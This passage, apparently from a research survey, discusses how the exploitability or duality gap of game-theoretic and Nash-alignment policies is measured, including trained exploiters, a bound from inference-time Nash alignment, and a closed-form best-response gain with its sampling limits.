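Researchers who work on games train or compute that opponent. *NashPG* (2025), a study of a policy-gradient method for two-player games, computes exact best responses in two small poker games by enumerating every situation a player can face. For larger games, it trains a new opponent against a frozen copy of the policy at each checkpoint and uses head-to-head matches only as a supplement. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) also trains an opponent, called an exploiter, against frozen copies of Solly, an AI that plays Liar's Poker. Because each copy is fixed, the exploiter faces an ordinary learning problem and a small network is enough. In a three-player version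 of the game, the exploiter's average winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against Solly's later checkpoints.

None of the language-model comparisons above includes such an exploiter. Zhou et al. and Tiapkin et al. measured duality gaps or suboptimality only in synthetic games. Nan et al. also define the duality gap, but they judge their language models by chat benchmarks with fixed opponents. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) defines a duality gap too, but reports gains on instruction-following benchmarks. A search for 2026 experiments measuring a trained language model's exploitability found none.

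The closest result is a theorem in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), which bounds the duality gap of a policy that mixes over N responses sampled for a prompt. The gap is at most 5εC when N is at least 4C log(2/ε), where ε describes the error of the preference estimates and C is a coverage constant. The bound is informative only to the extent that ε and C are known.

For the regularized game, there is also a formula for the gain of the strongest opponent. The best reply to a frozen policy π is an RLHF solution, so its payoff follows from the normalizing constant. Subtracting the 1/2 that π earns against itself gives

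τ log E_ref[exp(p(y≻π)/τ)] + τ KL(π‖π_ref) − 1/2,

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. The expression is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. One can estimate the KL term from samples of π and the first term from samples of the reference, without training an exploiter.

This would be practical at τ = 1.0, the value selected for online IPO in the summarization study. The exponential lies between 1 and 2.7, so 1,000 reference samples for a prompt would give the first term a standard error below 0.02 if their win rates were known. Estimating the win rates takes further comparisons, and noise in the estimates biases the result upward.

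At τ = 0.01, the exponential can reach exp(100), and the average may depend on a single excellent response that the reference policy almost never generates. Sampling would miss that response and make the policy look less exploitable than it is. One would instead have to train an exploiter with p(y≻π) as the reward and the same KL penalty. A successful exploiter would prove that the policy is not at the equilibrium, but a failure could just mean that the exploiter was not good enough.
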